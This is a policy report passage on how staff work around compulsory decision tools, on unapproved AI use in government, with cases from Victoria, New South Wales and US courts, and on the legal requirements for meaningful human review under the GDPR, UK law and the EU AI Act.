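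That leaves the screener and supervisor with at least three options. They can use the official override, which is not a workaround because the county provides it. They can describe the allegation in milder terms when they enter it, which may lower the score. Or they can follow the score and send an investigator they think the family doesn't need.

*A Situational Perspective on Workarounds in IT-enabled business processes* (2014), a set of case studies, found that employees compare risks and benefits before they depart from a procedure. In Allegheny, staff had to explain each override in writing, which they found tedious, and they doubted anyone used the explanations. An analytics team also discussed override rates at monthly meetings. Nobody knew of an official limit, but some staff believed they had exceeded an unspoken one in certain months. "You don't want to be accused of not using the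 tool," one worker said. But agreeing with the tool used up caseworkers' time and put a family through an investigation. One screener guessed that the county would need at least 50% more caseworkers if staff always followed the score.

Some screeners and supervisors said they sometimes agreed with the tool against their own judgement. County policy is for screeners to use the score as one part of a wider assessment. A worker who agrees in order to avoid paperwork or criticism has skipped that assessment, so it seems fair to call this a workaround, even though it looks like full compliance.

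This leads to an investigation and to complaints from caseworkers, who cannot see the score and so don't know why the case reached them. It also makes the record misleading, because the county's figures show a worker agreeing with the tool, and anyone who studies override rates will count that as a success. Workers also believed they disagreed with the tool less often than before, partly because they had stopped expecting their feedback to change it.

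Alter's sequence helps identify where a manager could intervene, but it has not been rigorously tested. Alter developed it to fit the published examples, many of which lacked the detail to confirm every step, and found no accounts of workarounds that people considered and then abandoned. It therefore does little to explain why one screener files the override while another gives in. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019), in *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, add that researchers have used "workaround" for different kinds of behaviour, which casts doubt on some of the theory built on those studies.

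### Quiet non-use

The simplest way around a compulsory tool is to use it as little as possible. *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (Brayne and Christin, 2021) reports fieldwork in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court that had both adopted predictive algorithms. Police and legal professionals both resisted by foot-dragging, among other ways. Brayne and Christin trace the resentment behind it to fears among staff that the algorithms would make their skills less valuable and help managers watch them. Pennsylvania's judges could openly ignore their sentencing tool because its advice was optional.

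Fieldwork of this kind can show that foot-dragging happens and why, but it is poor at measuring how often. Researchers have watched people use hospital barcode systems closely enough to count workarounds, although these systems are not AI. A nurse scans the patient's wristband and the medicine, and the computer gives a warning if they don't match the prescription. Like human review of AI output, scanning takes time on every case and usually finds nothing wrong.

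In *Compliance with intended use of Bar Code Medication Administration*, Patterson, Rogers and colleagues (2006) followed 28 nurses as they gave out medicines in US veterans' hospitals. Eight of the 15 nurses in acute care (53%) scanned wristbands to identify patients, compared with one of the 13 in long-term care (8%). This is a large gap, although the groups were small. In long-term care, nurses see the same patients for months and wristbands wear out, so scanning probably seemed less necessary and more trouble. The nurses knew they were being watched, so they may have scanned more than usual.

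A larger Dutch study partly avoided this problem by not telling nurses exactly what the observers were recording. In van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020), *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, observers in four hospitals watched 272 nurses give 5,793 doses and saw at least one workaround for 62.7% of the doses. The most common workarounds (36%) were departures from the basic procedure, such as not scanning at all. Another 28% involved identifying the patient, often because the patient had no barcoded wristband.

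Workload was the strongest predictor of workarounds. The odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high (plausible range 2.9 to 10.8) on shifts with six or more patients per nurse as on shifts with five or fewer. For example, if nurses used a workaround for half of doses on the quieter shifts, odds 5.6 times as high would mean about 85% on the busier ones. A nurse's experience made no clear difference. This suggests that more staff would reduce workarounds more than extra training would, although the study tested neither.

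### Changing what goes in

Staff can also use the tool but give it inaccurate information. Brayne and Christin found this in policing and the courts as well, and call it data obfuscation. In Allegheny, one worker avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when entering a case if that seemed likely to raise the score unfairly. This was one person out of 13, and the researchers did not count how often it happened.

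In 2018, after screeners complained that the tool ignored what callers were alleging, its developers added the field that this worker adjusted, with broad categories such as "Neglect" and "Parent/Child Conflict". The field partly addressed the complaint, but it also became one of the few places where a screener's own interpretation could influence the score.

There are better numbers on drug cabinets in US veterans' hospitals, though these aren't about AI either. Staff must enter a patient's name to open some cabinets, but the cabinets don't check it against a list of patients. Staff can type "John Doe", the name of an operating room or, on one brand, a generic code such as "Floor Stock". *Pharmacy Automated Dispensing Cabinets Need Improved Monitoring for Accountability over High-Risk Medications* (2025), a review by the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general (VA OIG), began with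 an anonymous complaint that one hospital was losing track of more than 160,000 doses a year in this way.

The inspectors estimated that staff at hospitals with that brand made 23,500 withdrawals of high-risk medicines under generic entries in the 2024 financial year, excluding controlled drugs. The hospitals could not fully account for 10,900 of them, or 46%. These figures don't show how common generic entries were, because they leave out withdrawals under a patient's name. Staff told the inspectors that generic entries were quicker or more convenient. The inspectors accepted that nurses sometimes need a drug immediately, but found that 121 of the 137 local policies and guidance documents they examined had no process for monitoring the use of generic entries.

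Staff can also work around barcode scanning. In one hospital study that Alter recounts, researchers found copies of patients' barcodes stuck to doorjambs, computer carts and the rings on nurses' belts. A nurse who scans one of these copies creates an electronic record of having identified the patient, even if no check took place.

### Complying on paper

In the custody example, the screener agreed with a score after deciding that it was wrong. Sometimes staff seem not to make a separate judgement. One Allegheny screener told the researchers that the tool had never changed their recommendation. The researchers then watched the same screener switch from closing a case to investigating it after seeing a high score. The screener explained, "I have to recommend it," but the score was below the level at which an investigation becomes the default.

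The researchers saw only seven screener recommendations and 14 supervisor decisions that involved the tool, so they could not estimate how common this was. But their observations are a reason to distrust interviews in which staff say that a score does not influence them. They also show that pressure to agree can extend beyond the cases the formal rule covers.

Deadlines can have the same effect as scores. Alter describes a British children's service that had to complete initial assessments within seven days, which was often impossible for complicated families. The service invented a category, "Review Initial Assessment", which hid that work on these cases was continuing. In another children's service, social workers under pressure to meet targets logged some cases as complete while holding them for further review. Staff in both services kept working on the difficult cases but did not accurately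 record how long the work took.

### Keeping a second record

When an official system makes information hard to find or use, staff often keep it somewhere else. *I know I shouldn't but …*, a 2025 study of hospital nurses, describes some who gave medicines from a printed copy of the electronic record and signed for them on the computer before or afterwards. Others memorised the details. A printout is convenient at the bedside, but it will not show changes a doctor makes to the prescription after it is printed.

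In another of Alter's examples, social workers typed families' contact details at the top of their case reports because the module meant for this information took too many clicks. Anyone who read the report could see the details, but a search of the module would have missed them.

*Making AI Work* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a generative AI project at the University of Technology Sydney from the point of view of Lee, an administrator. Lee wanted colleagues without technical skills to be able to ask Microsoft Copilot about a staff development fund, but the fund's transaction log would exceed 35,000 rows a year for a single faculty, too much for the model to take in at once. Lee therefore built a more elaborate second system, writing a program to combine and summarise the records and giving the summaries to a customised version of Copilot.

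Lee had to get around people as well as a technical limit. One manager suggested tying an earlier project to a centrally managed system, which Lee took as an attempt to bury it in bureaucracy. A senior leader demanded central approval and a budget of zero. Lee developed the workaround in private and later looked for allies in other faculties. Through the workaround, hundreds of academics now receive timely and accurate financial statements, according to *The invisible labour of making AI functional with workarounds*, a news item from UTS CIC, one of the university's research centres.

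Lee and colleagues argue that workarounds like this complete a product that its makers left unfinished, so organisations should not treat them simply as disobedience. That is a reasonable view of the program, since Copilot could not do the job without it, but a less convincing reason to avoid central approval. They acknowledge that the result was a shadow system, outside the university's official controls. If the program dropped a category of spending, every summary would be wrong, and Copilot could not detect the error.

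The account also gives only Lee's perspective, drawn from field notes, memories and emails, and it presents the managers' motives as Lee perceived them. Lee's manager and academic supervisors are among the co-authors. No one required Lee to use Copilot, so the case is better evidence of how staff adapt generative AI than of how they respond to being required to use it.

### Defeating a safeguard or protecting a client

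Barcode scanning is the clearest case against workarounds, because the safeguard they bypass seems to work. According to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, a bulletin on medical errors, studies have found that barcode systems can reduce medication errors by 65% to 86%. Some of the remaining errors that hospitals reported involved workarounds or ignored alerts. Van der Veen and colleagues had also found that workarounds were associated with medication errors in the same Dutch hospitals. Overwork could cause both, so the association may exaggerate the harm, but a nurse who scans a barcode on a doorjamb instead of one on the patient loses the protection against treating the wrong person.

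False entries can also do damage long after the case is over. The Allegheny tool uses the types of allegation in past referrals as well as the current one. If a screener softens an entry today to spare a family an unnecessary investigation, that entry will feed into the score the next time someone reports the family, when the danger may be real. Developers who later train a new model on the same records won't be able to tell which entries screeners adjusted.

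Such distortions can be large. Alter cites a study of stroke patients in two New England states during the 1980s. After payments to hospitals began to depend on the diagnosis, the share of patients with the more severe diagnosis, which paid more, rose from 28% to 72%. Better diagnosis might explain some of the rise, but a model trained on those records could easily treat a change in billing as a change in disease.

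Even when staff use a tool as required, the data may still be poor. Heavier policing of a neighbourhood leads to more arrests there, so an algorithm said to find the most crime may only be finding the most police, according to an article on Brayne's research in Los Angeles in the University of Texas magazine *Life & Letters* (2020). An Allegheny screener similarly worried that an investigation prompted by the tool could itself make the removal it predicts more likely, because only the county can remove a child.

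Allegheny also provides the best evidence that staff can protect people from a bad score. In one case, workers overrode a score that seemed to be high mainly because the tool had counted a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that workers also caught many erroneous scores, and GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that their decisions reduced the tool's racial disparities. But most of this is evidence for discretion rather than for workarounds. The workers who discounted the father's record used an open override that left a reason on file. A screener who had quietly left him out of the data might have reached the same result, but nobody reviewing the case could have checked why.

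Workarounds can also lead to better design. Patterson, Rogers and Render studied the veterans' hospitals and, in *Fifteen best practice recommendations for bar-code medication administration* (2004), advised replacing long-term patients' wristbands every week so that they would scan reliably. *Workarounds as Generative Mechanisms* concludes that workarounds can become official practice or prompt a redesign if the organisation has suitable ways to act on them. Staff have little reason to reveal a workaround if their managers treat it only as misconduct.

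It helps to judge a workaround by the purpose of the rule it breaks. Alter quotes a definition from research on local government in which a workaround breaks a procedure but serves the intent behind the policy. Using a generic code at a drug cabinet may fit this definition if the dose appears in the patient's own record, because the hospital can still trace it. The inspectors' estimate implies that hospitals could trace about 54% of the withdrawals this way. For the rest, the code defeated the purpose of asking for a name.

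A worker's reason for working around the tool is more credible if it is specific and was recorded at the time of the decision. Someone can check a note that a father has been in jail since March, but not a later claim that the score felt wrong. Who benefits also matters. If screeners soften allegations mainly for families like their own, they resemble Boston's housing clerks, who bent the rules for favoured tenants. An agency could look for such favouritism by having a second person code a random sample of recorded calls without seeing the score, then comparing the results with what the screeners entered.

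Removing the suspected obstacle is a more direct test. If nurses start scanning once patients have readable wristbands, the wristbands were probably the problem. If they don't, the cause may be workload, or a belief that the check is pointless. Allegheny could run a similar test by waiving the written explanation for a random half of its high-scoring cases. A rise in overrides would show that the paperwork had been deterring staff, but not whether the extra overrides were sound. To find that out, the county would have to compare how children in the two halves fared, for example by counting serious injuries treated in hospital. Removals from home would be a poor measure, because a family that nobody investigates is unlikely to lose a child, however dangerous the home.

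## How unapproved AI tools enter government work and what has gone wrong

Staff can also get past an obstacle by using AI products for work without their employer's authorisation, a practice often called shadow AI.

Whether a use of an AI tool is unapproved can depend on the account, the data and the task as well as the product. *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026), guidance from the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), a privacy regulator in Australia, covers free versions of products such as ChatGPT and Claude. It allows public employees to enter information that is already public or cleared for release, but not personal information. Separate guidance applies to versions that an agency buys and runs in a secure environment.

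### Why staff use products nobody approved

The usual explanation for unapproved AI use in government is that a worker is short of time, has no good official tool, knows of a free product that would do the job and doesn't expect anyone to notice.

Many agencies have no official AI tool. In an EY survey cited in Forrester's *Small Purchases, Big Risks*, 59% of US state and local government respondents said their agency had made one available, compared with 72% of federal respondents. Butler (2026) points out in *Shadow AI in government* that official software often takes a long time to get through procurement, while consumer products are available immediately. Approved tools may also be too weak for what staff need. In a Cybernews survey of more than 1,000 US employees, not specifically in government, 52% said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33% said these fully met their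 needs, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*. Australian Treasury staff had a similar complaint about Copilot.

AI subscriptions can cost too little to trigger purchasing controls. At $20 to $30 a month each, a year's subscriptions for a team of ten cost $2,400 to $3,600. Forrester puts the threshold for authorising spending as low as $5,000 in some American states, so a manager could equip the whole team without procurement staff noticing. The manager may be allowed to spend the money even though nobody has checked what the supplier does with the data.

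The IT department is also unlikely to find out what staff type into a chatbot. According to OVIC's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), browsing logs record that someone visited the ChatGPT website, but not what they entered or what came back. Colleagues often know more than the IT department. The child protection worker's team had known about the ChatGPT use for three or four months, possibly longer. In the Cybernews survey, most of those who had shared possibly sensitive information with an unapproved tool said their direct manager knew they used such tools and supported it.

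A worker who uses an unapproved AI tool saves time immediately, while a leak or a mistake would mainly hurt the client or the agency. Besides time pressure, Socitm, a British association for people who run public-sector technology, lists curiosity and the wish not to be left behind as motives. A better official tool might not remove these other motives.

### AI features in approved software

Some staff may use AI without realising it. Software companies add AI features to products that agencies already use, and Forrester warns that grammar checkers and report editors can send sensitive text to outside services. For example, a benefits clerk might accept a suggestion to rewrite a paragraph about a claimant's illness. The suggestion looks like a spelling correction to the clerk, but the software may have sent the paragraph to a language model on another company's servers. The agency may have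 approved the word processor before it had that feature.

Butler notes that network monitoring can miss this kind of use because it happens inside approved platforms. Bans can also leave gaps. In 2024 OVIC ordered Victoria's child-protection department to block its child-protection staff from using a list of AI products, including Grammarly and Copilot, but exempted AI features in commonly used search engines. A worker who could not open ChatGPT could still have typed a client's details into a search box and received an AI-written answer.

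It is hard to say how often staff use AI unknowingly. Surveys are a poor measure because people cannot report use they don't know about.

### How common unapproved use is

Butler reports that about 27% of government professionals use AI tools their organisation has not approved, compared with 34% of professionals across all sectors. The 34% comes from Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,816 people in 62 countries who work in law, tax, audit, accounting, compliance, risk and global trade, some of them in government departments. The 27% is therefore an estimate for government lawyers, auditors and similar professionals, and it may not apply to caseworkers or police officers.

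Thomson Reuters also does not give the number of government respondents in the web version of the report. If a tenth of the respondents worked in government, the margin of error on the 27% would be about six points either way, almost as large as the gap between government and everyone else. The company also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells AI tools to these professions and argues that general-purpose products are not good enough for them.

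Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026*, produced for the Center for Data Innovation and sponsored by Google, contains much higher figures. Among enthusiastic AI users in "low-enablement environments", where staff have little access to approved tools and technical support, 64% reported using personal logins and 70% used AI for work without their manager knowing. *Shadow AI Crisis*, an article from the data-security company Kiteworks, at one point applies these percentages to all public servants in agencies without approved tools, not just enthusiastic AI users, which makes the problem look bigger than the survey can support.

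Public First's *Methodology* describes 3,335 respondents from online panels, about 300 in each of ten countries. Only 13% were frontline or service delivery workers. The questions also don't quite measure unapproved use, since employees may use an approved tool without telling a manager.

Other surveys have similar problems of definition. More than half of the professionals in the Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) used publicly available AI tools, compared with the 34% who admitted to unsanctioned use in the other survey. The samples differ, but the gap suggests that many employers allow public tools. Socitm cites a 2024 survey by Gartner, a research firm, in which 45% of public-sector employees admitted to using generative AI without formal approval, but gives no details about the respondents.

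OVIC reports that Victoria's Department of Families, Fairness and Housing checked its logs for July to December 2023 and found that nearly 900 of its roughly 7,000 employees had opened the ChatGPT website on a work device. This estimate doesn't rely on staff reporting their own use, but it leaves out personal phones and other AI products, and it includes harmless visits.

| Source | Who was covered | What counted | Result | Who produced or paid for it |
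|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters and Butler, 2026 | 1,816 professionals, some in government | Tools the organisation had not sanctioned | 34% overall, about 27% in government | A company that sells AI tools to professionals |
| Public First, late 2025 | 3,335 public employees in ten countries | Personal logins; use without the manager knowing | 64% and 70%, among enthusiastic users with low enablement only | Google sponsored it |
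| Gartner, 2024, cited by Socitm | Public-sector employees | Generative AI without formal approval | 45% | A research and advisory firm |
| Cybernews, reported by the Journal of Accountancy | More than 1,000 US employees | Tools the employer had not formally approved | 59% | A cybersecurity news site |
| Department logs in Victoria, 2023, reported by OVIC | About 7,000 employees of one department | Any visit to the ChatGPT website on a work device | Almost 13% | The department itself |

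Going by the Thomson Reuters and Gartner figures, perhaps a quarter to a half of office-based public employees have used an unapproved AI product. This report has no comparable figure for frontline workers, who handle some of the most sensitive information. In an internal survey by the City of Boston, about six in ten employees had tried generative AI and one in four used it regularly at work, according to Apolitical, a network for public servants. Neither that survey nor the ten-country survey by Esnaashari and colleagues separates approved from unapproved use, so they can't refine the estimate.

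### Whether poor tools cause the behaviour

None of these surveys shows that people turn to unapproved tools because approved ones are missing or unsuitable. Each survey covered a single period, so at best it can show that the two occur together.

Public First's index partly builds in the link between low enablement and personal logins, because a person's enablement score depends in part on whether they use workplace or personal tools. If two clerks in the same office have the same approved chatbot but one prefers to use a personal ChatGPT account, that clerk gets a lower enablement score and is more likely to be counted as working in a "low-enablement environment". The index then shows that personal logins are common in such environments, although both clerks had the same tools.

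Poor provision can also lead people to do without AI at work. Public First found that in low-enablement organisations, 33% of those who used AI in their personal lives never used it at work. Differences in enthusiasm may partly explain why some staff go without while others use personal logins. Unapproved use could also affect provision, if agencies buy an official tool because they discover that staff are already using their own.

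A stronger test would compare similar staff who did and did not receive an approved tool. The Department for Business and Trade assigned some of its Copilot licences at random. An agency that did the same could compare how often staff with and without a licence visited outside chatbots, although it would miss use on their personal phones. Without such a test, the best evidence on motives comes from individual cases.

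### A child-protection report in Victoria

When child-protection workers in Victoria ask the Children's Court to protect a child, they write a report on the risks the child faces and the parents' ability to provide care. Around September 2023, one worker used ChatGPT to draft a report on a young child whose parents faced charges for sexual offences, though not against the child. The worker's manager reviewed the report and signed it off before it went to the court.

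About a week later, a lawyer for the Department of Families, Fairness and Housing read the report on the day of another hearing and noticed its odd language and inadequate risk assessment. The report described how the father had used a child's doll for sexual purposes, but later cited the same doll as evidence of the parents' strengths because they had provided "age-appropriate toys". The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. OVIC concluded that the original report had played down the risk to the child but had not changed any decision by the department or the court.

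The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and make the work look more professional, but denied entering personal information. Nobody else could see the prompts, but OVIC found it more likely than not that the worker had entered names and other personal details. Names appeared often in the passages that seemed to come from ChatGPT, and someone trying to save time was unlikely to have removed them all and put them back afterwards. Colleagues also indicated that the worker had typed in clients' names when demonstrating ChatGPT. OVIC's inference is reasonable, though the department maintained that nobody could confirm it definitively.

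Nobody had authorised the worker to use ChatGPT, but no departmental rule dealt with it specifically. The department said the worker had broken its general policy on acceptable use of technology. It had briefed managers and leaders on the risks of generative AI in May 2023, but not other staff. Guidance for all staff against entering client information came out on 25 October, after the incident. OVIC therefore held the department responsible for serious breaches of two privacy principles, which required reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and secure.

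The department then reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year and found signs of ChatGPT use in 100 of them. Reviewers looked for clues such as American spelling, unusually sophisticated language and overly positive descriptions of families. They sometimes disagreed about whether a strange passage came from ChatGPT or from poor practice, so the real number could be higher or lower. One file described a dirty home almost as a novel would, including "mildew creeping up the walls". It is impossible to tell from the text alone whether the worker saw the mildew or ChatGPT invented it. The reviewers thought none of the other cases had the same potential effect on the assessment of risk, and OVIC agreed after reading nine samples.

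The department learned even less by asking staff. In April 2024 its chief information officer emailed the nearly 900 employees who had visited the ChatGPT website and asked them for examples of safe and constructive use, but only ten replied.

ChatGPT was much weaker in 2023 than today's models, which might well recognise the doll as evidence of danger. But a better model would not solve the problem of disclosure. OVIC has since made its position on decisions clearer, advising in its June 2026 guidance against using public AI tools for any decision or assessment that may have consequences for individuals.

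### An upload of flood victims' data in New South Wales

The Resilient Homes Program in New South Wales helps flood-affected homeowners sell, strengthen or relocate their homes. Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a contractor at the agency that runs it uploaded a spreadsheet of more than 12,000 rows to ChatGPT. The file contained personal information about 2,031 people, including addresses, dates of birth and health information, according to the NSW Reconstruction Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*. It did not include bank details or passport, driver's licence or tax file numbers.

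Kristie Clarke, an executive director at the authority, told a parliamentary hearing that the contractor had used a personal ChatGPT account and breached the state government's IT policies (Butcher, 2026, *New details emerge on RA data breach*). The authority's monitoring systems detected the file, but it took months to work out whose information was in it. The contractor first handed over the wrong files, and the authority had to ask several times for the right ones. Forensic specialists then had to sort through more than 10,000 records. The responsible minister was not formally told until July, and the residents were not told until October, seven months after the upload.

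The NSW Reconstruction Authority found no evidence that any third party had obtained the data and considered the risk of misuse low. But its public register of breaches lists the period of exposure as "Ongoing", presumably because the authority cannot be sure of getting the information back. The authority does not say what the contractor wanted ChatGPT to do, so the case does not show whether the official tools were inadequate.

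### Unauthorised software in housing decisions

A team at another New South Wales agency used an unauthorised AI product even though the agency already had approved ones. The team prepared reports for the Housing Delivery Authority, a panel of three senior officials who advise the planning minister on which large housing proposals should follow a state-run approval route. On 31 October 2025 the planning department received a report about the software. The minister then requested an outside review, which Duncan carried out (*Independent Process Review of the Housing Delivery Authority*, 2025).

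Staff had used the software to extract information from council websites, answer questions about development applications, format addresses and summarise minutes. It also summarised public submissions about developments and rated how positive they were on a scale from 0 to 5. Planning staff then added their own advice, and senior officials reviewed the reports. Duncan concluded that the software did not carry out assessments, but this is hard to reconcile with the ratings, which require some judgement. The people Duncan interviewed knew about the state's AI policy but did not know that the team was using the software.

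The approved products included Microsoft Copilot, and Duncan saw no sign that the unauthorised software worked better. This counts against the idea that staff use unapproved tools only when their employer offers none, though the approved products may still have been awkward for this task. Duncan did not interview the executive director responsible for the team, because of a separate process, and did not establish why the team chose the software.

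The department checked 72 reports and found no errors, and Duncan, who also reviewed 30 of them, found none. This is reassuring, but even if the 72 had been chosen at random, the error rate across all reports could still be as high as about 4%. They were not chosen at random, since 42 were the reports due at the panel's next meetings.

A mistake in the first report would probably be caught if the proposal was successful, because successful proposals then go through a detailed assessment before final approval. Unsuccessful proposals get no second assessment on this route, so Duncan recommended checking every report prepared with the software for an unsuccessful proposal and finding a way to reconsider any proposal affected by a material error.

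### Court orders and use-of-force reports in the United States

In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had issued an opinion in a shareholder lawsuit that included invented quotations and misreported the outcomes of earlier cases. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in education with an order that named people who were not parties to the case and cited testimony that was not in the record. Lawyers in both cases pointed out the errors. In October Senator Chuck Grassley published letters in which the judges explained that staff had used AI.

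Neals wrote that a law-school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against both the judge's policy and the law school's. This was a clear case of unapproved use, although Neals had told staff about the policy only verbally and put it in writing afterwards. In Wingate's court, a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search product, to help draft the order from public case documents. Wingate attributed the failure to skipped checks, not to the use of a banned product, so this case is better evidence of poor review than of unapproved use. Both judges wrote that the faulty documents were drafts that had entered the public record before the normal review was complete.

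There is less evidence about immigration agents. In a November 2025 opinion on the use of force against protesters and journalists in the Chicago area, Judge Sara Ellis described body-camera footage of an agent asking ChatGPT to write a report narrative from a brief sentence about the encounter and several images. Ellis wrote that this use of ChatGPT undermined the agents' credibility and might explain why their reports did not match the footage.

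Ellis identified at least one such instance, which is not enough to show that the practice was common or that it caused the mismatches. The opinion also did not settle whether the agent was allowed to use ChatGPT. Even an approved product would be poorly suited to this task, because a use-of-force report is supposed to record what the officer saw and why the officer acted, and a model given one sentence and some pictures can only guess at whatever they leave out.

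### Confidentiality, public records and appeals

OVIC considers that entering personal information into a public AI tool may count as disclosing it to the company that owns the tool, even if the user has switched off chat history and opted out of model training. Removing names does not necessarily make the information anonymous, because a description of a child's injuries, school and parents' criminal charges could still identify the family.

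The output can also raise privacy problems. OVIC treats an AI-generated statement about a person as newly collected personal information, which an agency must have a proper reason to collect. In one of OVIC's hypothetical scenarios, a teacher enters notes about a student and asks a chatbot to draft an email to the parents. The teacher dislikes the tone and asks for another version. The new version contains a different opinion of the student, and the teacher sends it.

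The known harm from disclosure is modest so far. In Victoria, the child's parents and carer said they felt anxious and overwhelmed when they learned of the disclosure. In New South Wales, the authority found no misuse of the flood victims' data. But an agency cannot easily prove that nobody has copied information it no longer controls.

Personal accounts also make it harder to keep proper records. Victorian agencies have to preserve public records and destroy personal information they no longer need. If the only copy of a prompt is in an employee's ChatGPT account, the agency may be unable to do either. It then depends on the employee's cooperation, just as the New South Wales authority depended on its contractor, who supplied the wrong files. Butler writes that American freedom-of-information and record-keeping rules were not designed for unapproved outside AI platforms. Someone who requests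 a case file may receive the finished report but not the prompt behind it or the drafts the worker rejected.

Gaps like these can affect an appeal. After Wingate replaced the faulty Mississippi order and removed the original from the public docket, the state's lawyers asked him to restore it so that the appeal court would have a complete record, but he refused. The lawyers at least knew that an earlier version existed and what was wrong with it. A housing developer whose proposal failed because of a faulty AI summary would have had much less information, since even the senior officials who reviewed the reports did not know about the software.

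## What the law asks of the human reviewer

Unapproved tools get no official review. For approved tools, laws seek to ensure a human check in two ways. Some restrict decisions made without a person but don't specify how much the person must do. Others list what a reviewer must be able to do, such as understand the tool's limits and reject its output.

### When a person's approval does not count

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if a law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards, if the decision is necessary for a contract, or if the person explicitly consents to it.

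Suppose a tool compares benefit claims with payroll records and recommends stopping a woman's housing benefit because she earned too much in May. Her employer pays her every four weeks, and two paydays fell in May. Her yearly income has not changed. Losing the benefit is a significant effect, so Article 22 applies if the decision is "solely" automated.

A decision is solely automated if the software stops the payment and sends the letter by itself. Regulators would probably say the same if a clerk got a list of 90 recommendations, with names and scores but no payslips, selected them all and clicked "approve". Green quotes guidance from the UK's data protection regulator that a decision does not escape Article 22 "just because a human has 'rubber-stamped' it". The EU's data protection authorities likewise required more than "a token gesture".

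If the clerk instead opens the file, looks at the payslips and has the power to keep the benefit going, a person has made the decision. That is true even if the clerk misses the second payday and wrongly agrees with the tool, because the legal test concerns the clerk's involvement rather than the accuracy of the decision.

It is harder to say whether a court would count a clerk's review as real if the clerk reads the file but needs a team leader's permission to reject a recommendation, and thinks that asking too often would look bad. The EDPS includes the belief that operators have real authority in its list of mistaken assumptions about oversight. Operators may not override the system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to be right, or feel unqualified to challenge it.

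A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice makes it less important who gives final approval to a decision. The court held that a German credit agency's automated score was itself an automated decision where a lender drew strongly on it to refuse a loan. The score in that case passed from one company to another, so it is less certain how the ruling applies to a tool used within a single benefits agency. But the ruling suggests asking how far the score determined the outcome, as well as who approved it.

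Article 22 may soon change. The Commission has proposed that it no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) noted that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the change. The member states settled their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and the next step was negotiation between the EU institutions (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The existing Article 22 applies until those talks produce a law.

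Britain has already replaced Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act permits more solely automated decisions than Article 22 did, provided the agency informs the person and lets them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, which many disability claims contain. The Act moves the word "meaningful" from guidance into law, but does not specify how long a reviewer should spend on a case or what they should look at.

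### What the EU AI Act adds

The AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision, so an agency cannot avoid its duties by adding a reviewer. The Act's Annex III list of high-risk uses includes tools that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. A tool that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task can fall outside the high-risk rules, unless it profiles people. Some text-generating tools that summarise files may therefore be exempt from duties that would apply to a scoring tool.

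*Article 14*, the European Commission's official online text of the oversight article, lists five things a high-risk system must enable its reviewers to do. The right-hand column below applies them to the clerk in the housing case.

| What the reviewer must be able to do | What it could mean for the clerk |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for problems | Know that the tool adds up pay by calendar month and misreads four-weekly wages |
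| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Know that an alert can make an ordinary payslip look suspicious |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 92 is a probability or only a rank |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system | Keep the benefit in payment |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | Halt the batch after finding several four-weekly earners in it |

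These requirements cover how the provider designs and supplies the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out separate duties for the agency that uses it. The agency must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when it uses the system to make or assist decisions about them.

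Neither article mentions time. An agency could argue that Article 26 leaves it free to organise its own resources, including how many cases it gives each clerk. A regulator could reply that "necessary support" includes enough time to find a reason for disagreeing. The second reading seems better, since reviewers can make little use of their authority to reject a recommendation if they don't have time to read the file. But the articles also don't require evidence that reviewers catch errors, and reviewers who are aware of automation bias can still be influenced by it.

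The Act requires a second reviewer for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition from a distance. An agency may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate, though a wrong match in these fields can do great harm.

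None of these high-risk duties applies yet, as of December 2026. They were due to start for Annex III uses in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including benefits.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.
- 2 August 2030 at the latest for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

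A government agency that starts using a benefits tool in November 2027 could have until August 2030 to comply if it makes no significant change to the tool's design.

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament Research briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

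The amendments, as set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, do not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but they weaken a general duty on staff knowledge. Organisations previously had to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Now they must take measures to support it, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. An agency could comply by running a training course that taught its clerks very little. Article 26 will be stricter for high-risk systems, requiring reviewers to have the necessary competence.

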